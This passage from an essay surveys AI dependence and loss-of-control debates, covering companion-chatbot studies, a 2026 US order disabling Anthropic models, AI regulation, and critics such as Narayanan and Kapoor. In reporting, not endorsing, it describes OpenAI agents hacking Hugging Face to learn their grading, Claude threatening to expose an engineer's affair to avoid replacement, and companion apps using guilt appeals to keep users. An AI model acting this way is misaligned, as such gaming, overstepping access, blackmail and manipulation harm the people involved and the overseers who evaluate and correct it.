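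*From Reliance to Overreliance* examined 114 transcripts donated by 110 users of Character.ai and Replika, excluding pure storytelling. It found behaviour associated with emotional overreliance in 63 percent of the transcripts and visible signs of harm, such as strained or neglected relationships, in 12 transcripts (10.5 percent). These percentages apply only to adults who agreed to share their conversations.

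### An order that switched off two models

An organisation can lose access to AI for reasons that have nothing to do with its own conduct or its supplier's wishes. In June 2026, this happened within four days:

- **9 June:** Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model.
- **10 June:** A well-known figure in the field published what he said was a way around its safeguards.
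- **12 June:** The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a more advanced model with tightly limited access. Anthropic disabled both for everyone that night.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explains that Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a service shared by all its customers. As a result, an American company also lost access to the models.

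Anthropic said that the government had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wanted a transparent process set out in law, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government had already put Anthropic on a supply blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That history doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, though it may make it look that way. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's approach as licensing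 in practice, although an executive order from earlier in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The case shows that a government can control access to an AI system that organisations around the world use, but it provides little evidence that they depended on it. Fable 5 was three days old, few customers can have reorganised their work around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. For the same reason, the order is weak evidence against the fourth claim, that society as a whole could lose control. The government stopped two of the world's most capable models in an evening, but at a time when stopping them caused little disruption. An order to shut down every model that hospitals and banks had used for five years would be a much harder test of society's control.

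### Chinese models in American companies

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on Chinese AI models, which they think are already hard to remove from American companies. Airbnb, DoorDash and other American companies have adopted the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives.

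If the estimate is right, it supports the first two claims for companies, which have been studied much less than individuals. But the chairs were arguing for restrictions, and a long removal time strengthens the case for acting soon. They also published the report shortly after their party lost its House majority, while Congress was considering tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. An independent test would be to ask a few of these companies to move one service to an American model and time the move.

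Chinese developers also have less leverage over these companies than Anthropic or OpenAI has over its customers. Their models are open-weight, so a company can download the numbers that make up a model and run it on its own computers. The developer can stop publishing new versions, but it can't switch off copies that companies have already downloaded. The U.S. government is a more immediate threat to these companies' access.

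### Laws on manipulation and companions

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, but only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

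A chatbot that drove an isolated teenager towards serious self-harm could fall under this ban, but a companion that delays a goodbye by a minute almost certainly wouldn't. Dependence on the system itself is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so a lawyer for a lonely adult would have to argue that loneliness is a "social situation". The Act's examples of that are extreme poverty and membership of a minority. The article wouldn't help the shopkeeper, because nobody deceived her and a higher price for tax software is hardly the kind of harm it covers.

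California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If operators know that a user is a child, they must remind the child to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These specific duties make the law easier to enforce than one that requires proof of manipulation, but an operator could meet all of them and still build a companion that adults find very hard to leave.

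In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that addressed dependence more directly. The draft told providers not to make it a design goal to replace social contact or induce addiction, and to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also required them to let users leave without obstruction, which would cover the appeals to stay that some companion apps make when users say goodbye. Providers would also have to take steps such as giving notice before they withdrew a feature. Under that rule, Luka could not have removed erotic role-play without warning, as it did in February 2023. But the study of such changes by Do and colleagues suggests that notice alone might not have spared its users much distress.

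## Historical and sociological criticism of the risk

Many historians and social scientists are unconvinced that dependence on AI could end in a loss of human control. Some doubt that people will lose much. They point out that societies have adapted to powerful technologies before, and that researchers have often mistaken heavy use of a new medium for an illness. Others agree that AI harms people but think that those who warn of machines taking control should blame the companies instead. The first group tends to want less government action than the theorists of AI takeover propose, while the second often wants more.

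### Slow adoption and ordinary control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for calm in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They mean that it is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

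1. A new AI method changes little in society until someone builds a product with it and people adopt the product.
2. Each stage has its own speed limit, because users have to learn new habits, and organisations and laws have to change.
3. Large effects on society will therefore take decades, which leaves time to correct mistakes.
4. People and organisations will stay in control, and supervising AI will become a growing part of their jobs.

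If this is right, many people could depend on AI without their losses adding up to a society-wide loss of control. The evidence is mostly historical. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. They also note that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, nearly a year after companies first released them.

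Both examples also suggest a weakness in the argument. Inertia delays removal as well as adoption, which is why air traffic controllers still have the old equipment. A hospital group that took ten years to hand its drug orders to an AI system might need as long to take them back. And when people already have a service, the company can change what they use within a day. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically.

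The fourth step is the most doubtful because, as Bainbridge pointed out, automation weakens the skills supervisors need. Slow adoption doesn't solve this problem, since skills can also fade slowly.

The blogger theahura (2026) doubts that the supervising jobs will last. *AI is not a normal technology* argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. That seems too simple, because a law could require a pharmacist to approve every drug order even if an AI system did the job better. But if the pharmacist could no longer judge the orders, her approval would give her only formal control. Another reply, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

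The word "normal" has also drawn criticism from the other side. Watters (2026) rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

### How the argument has fared since 2025

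AI improved very quickly in 2026, but by the authors' own account this does not count against their framework. Their guide predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, and it warns readers not to change their minds over one disappointing model or one breakthrough. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers that July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework would hold unless there was a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

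During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This conflicted with the guide's claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

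They still think the incident supports their view that dangers will become apparent gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. This is a fair point about hacking, which leaves records and victims who complain. A slow loss of skill may leave neither, so people can't count on a similar warning.

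Their guide also repeats a prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since out-persuaded human experts in written conversation, but the experiment by Sabour and colleagues on bad choices did not compare AI with trained humans, so the prediction remains largely untested. Even if it is correct, it is only partly reassuring, because AI can talk to far more people at once than a human swindler can.

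How fast people adopt AI is a better test of the theory than how fast AI improves, and the record on adoption is mixed. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbot design, reports that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. People can confide in a chatbot without institutional approval, so personal dependence can spread without most of the obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals or banks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI companions and the harmful effects of sycophancy took most observers by surprise. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that institutions will suddenly lose control, but a much weaker reason to doubt that individuals will become dependent.

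Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent work is also less reassuring about institutions. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from July 2026 that warns of "enterprise lock-in", in which businesses become tied to one AI supplier. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still calls institutions an important source of stability, but says they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. If that is right, people will keep control only if those reforms are carried out.

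### Earlier alarms about new media

In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. The psychologist Amy Orben begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with this case. In Orben's account, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology and politicians ask scientists whether it is harmful. The scientists start almost from nothing, because no theory carries over from the last technology. Before they can answer, another technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

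People who raise alarms of this kind tend to repeat the same mistakes. They treat hours of use like doses of a drug, whatever the user is doing. They notice that heavy users are unhappy and assume the technology made them so. They also imagine a passive audience, although people choose what to watch and often change their habits when something stops being good for them. Some surveys of chatbot users are easy to misread in the same ways. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many people expected AI to be used to manipulate elections, and that this has not happened.

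But some past alarms were partly right. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warns that writing will weaken people's memories. It probably did, since few people today can recite an epic poem, but the loss mattered less than the king feared because books made up for it. Unlike a book on the shelf, an AI service could become more expensive or change its advice once its users have forgotten how to manage without it.

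AI also differs from radio in ways that bear on dependence. A radio drama was the same for every listener, while an AI system can answer questions and do a child's homework, and its maker can train it on users' approval. Trials of chatbots with and without memory suggest that not every such difference matters.

The evidence has also improved. Preston had no randomly assigned control group of children who went without radio, whereas Bastani and colleagues assigned school classes at random. The history of media panics is a good reason to distrust a survey in which heavy users are lonelier than other people, but little reason to distrust a randomised trial. However, such trials have so far covered only short periods.

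### When heavy use counts as an illness

Research on chatbots still uses Preston's word "addicted". A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, covering 12 studies, challenges this language. The problem often starts with the questionnaire, because researchers trying to measure addiction to something new can take a scale for gambling, gaming or social media and replace the name of the activity.

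Suppose researchers classify people as addicted to a chatbot if they answer yes to at least four of six questions: whether they think about it a lot, use it more than they used to, find that it relieves their worries, get irritable when they can't use it, have tried and failed to cut down, and have come into conflict with other people because of it. In the week before a tax deadline, a shopkeeper who uses a chatbot for her taxes might say yes to the first four because she is busy, and to the fifth because she has tried to save money by using a cheaper plan. She would be classified as addicted even though she was using the chatbot to finish her tax return. The same answers about gambling would be more worrying because no such task would explain them.

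In 2021, the psychologist Liam Satchell and colleagues reworded scales for social media addiction to ask about spending time with friends. Using the same scoring methods as social media addiction researchers, they classified 69 percent of their 807 participants as addicted to their friends.

Under the World Health Organization's definition, a person has gaming disorder only if they have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continue despite harm. The pattern must also seriously damage their life and normally last at least a year. A chatbot scale that measures only frequent use and strong feelings doesn't show that a user meets any of these criteria.

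This criticism shows that some estimates of addiction are probably too high, but it does not rule out harm. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study asked whether to shower or eat first, which is hard to dismiss as ordinary enthusiasm. Addiction scales can also miss dependence. A person who uses a chatbot twice a month and does whatever it recommends would get a low score, as would someone who feels no craving for an assistant but could not do her job without it.

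Attachment theory offers a way to describe strong feelings about chatbots without treating them as a disorder. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas argues that users of companion apps treat the companion much as people treat someone they are attached to. They try to stay close to it, turn to it for comfort and suffer when they lose it. It may also give them confidence in the rest of their lives, though he considers the evidence for this the most tentative. He thinks companions provoke unusually strong attachment because they respond to the user, seem to understand and are always available. In one study he cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship.

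This account can explain grief after an update without diagnosing anyone, just as a widow can miss her husband without being addicted to him. But De Freitas's method shares a weakness with the addiction scales, since he also takes signs from one kind of relationship and looks for them in another. One of his examples of seeking closeness is that some Replika users keep the app open while they work, but people also do this with email.

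De Freitas's most useful idea is that AI companions can exploit the wish to give care as well as the wish to receive it. When an app tells a user who is leaving that it exists only for her, she may stay because she doesn't want to abandon something that seems to need her. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are more attached, which researchers could test. He considers attachment potentially beneficial and wants companies to remove fake distress and guilt appeals, whereas a diagnosis of addiction would more naturally lead to treating the user.

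### Markets, bureaucracies and large models

Other critics think it is a mistake to treat AI systems as potential rulers at all. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. They view a large model mainly as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, develop this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They call it a "category error" to think of such models as emerging agents with their own motives.

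Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies makes dependence on systems that nobody fully understands look much less novel. A baker buys flour at a price that reflects harvests, fuel costs and the plans of millions of strangers. She can't check whether the price is right, and she would starve if she had to grow all her own food. A pensioner depends on an office whose rules he has never read. Neither the market nor the pension office wants anything, yet both have great power over people's lives. On this view, the useful questions are whom a system serves and what can restrain it.

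This argument is compatible with AI doing harm. Farrell and Shalizi describe AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution and note that earlier stages brought enormous shocks, which gave rise to the modern social sciences. People learned to live with markets and bureaucracies partly by creating institutions such as competition law, courts of appeal and trade unions. If the analogy holds, depending on AI becomes safer when people have similar protections, whether or not they understand the models.

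Comparing AI to markets and bureaucracies is only partly reassuring, because markets have collapsed and bureaucracies have carried out atrocities, and in both cases nobody outside could stop them quickly. Kulveit and colleagues could accept the whole comparison, since the gradual disempowerment they describe works through markets and states and doesn't require AI systems to have motives.

The comparison also works less well for AI agents than for chatbots. OpenAI's agents in effect broke into another system to find out how they would be graded, and a library does nothing like that. Farrell and Shalizi could correctly answer that bureaucracies also do things nobody ordered. But then it matters less whether an AI system is really an agent, because people would need ways to stop it in either case.

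Another difference is that no single company owns the flour market, and nobody can raise the price for one baker because she has forgotten how to do without flour. A company that runs a popular AI model can come close to doing this to users who depend on it.

### The company behind the machine

Other critics argue that companies are the exploiters, and that stories about machines seeking power help to hide this. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the problem to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. The organisers of a 1956 summer project needed a label to tie together several unrelated research problems and appeal to a funding agency. Bender argues that the label still works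 as marketing, because it groups systems that predict protein shapes with systems that write text, as if they were one technology.

In June 2026, *Thesis Eleven*, a journal of critical theory and historical sociology, published a more elaborate version of the criticism, *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality*. The paper places the fear of power-seeking AI in a long tradition of apocalyptic prophecy. It argues that the superintelligent agent in these predictions resembles a god or a demon, with human traits magnified beyond anything real. It also points to financial and personal ties between AI companies and some of the people who fund and write about the danger.

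The article then gives "power-seeking" a more ordinary meaning, based on the work of Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who treated objects as participants in social life. A thing seeks power if it tends to increase its future ability to act on others, whether or not it has a mind. Chatbots fit this definition because they need more data and computing to improve. They flatter people, remember them and encourage emotional and practical dependence, so people use them more and generate more data. This is close to the argument that dependence leads to exploitation, but it does not predict a takeover.

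Some of the article's case is weaker. It suggests that language models are poorly suited to solving open mathematical questions without human help, but AI has since solved famous ones. It also dismisses a test in which Claude threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid replacement, on the grounds that Claude was reproducing patterns from human writing and that the test had left it few options. Both points may be correct, but a threat sent without a motive can still frighten the person who receives it. An argument can also resemble a prophecy and be right. The resemblance and the money behind the argument are reasons to examine the evidence closely, but neither shows where the argument fails. The article also defines power-seeking so broadly that missiles and regulations could count, which makes it harder to say who is responsible.

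These critics also claim that fear of catastrophe distracts governments from the harm companies are doing now. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that mythological language misdirects public concern and derails regulation. That September, President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence" and that whoever won it would win. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI already influences who has power and locks governments into particular policies, citing a September 2023 statement by European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

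It is much harder to show that this attention distracted from existing problems. During the same years, the European Union banned some manipulative AI, Italy fined the company behind Replika, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. These measures may be inadequate, but governments can evidently pay attention to both.

The critics' argument about responsibility is stronger. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face succeeded partly because OpenAI had not adequately protected its own evaluation, and Kapoor and Narayanan think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But OpenAI presumably did not want the break-in, and deciding that the company should pay for the damage and should have taken precautions doesn't show that it controls its systems.

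### The choice to build chatbots

Companies also chose to make AI a conversational assistant, and *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that this choice was not neutral. A search engine returns several sources for the user to compare, and a spreadsheet shows the formula behind each figure. A chatbot usually gives one fluent answer without the intermediate steps or competing views. Users come to treat it as an authority and lose practice in judging for themselves, while employers and schools make the tool hard to avoid. Asking another company's chatbot may not help much. The paper cites an experiment in which models from several developers, asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of two answers.

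They would prefer more systems built for particular tasks, like those that already predict the weather or protein shapes. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes keeping the conversational format but having several AI characters disagree in front of the user, an idea it takes partly from games and art. Neither paper shows that its alternative would make people less dependent.

The school experiment by Bastani and colleagues provides some evidence that design matters, since students did worse after using GPT Base but not after using GPT Tutor. Both were chatbots, so a company may be able to avoid some of the harm while still offering a chatbot. Specialised tools that cannot hold a conversation, such as the AI system in the Polish colonoscopy study, may also cause deskilling.
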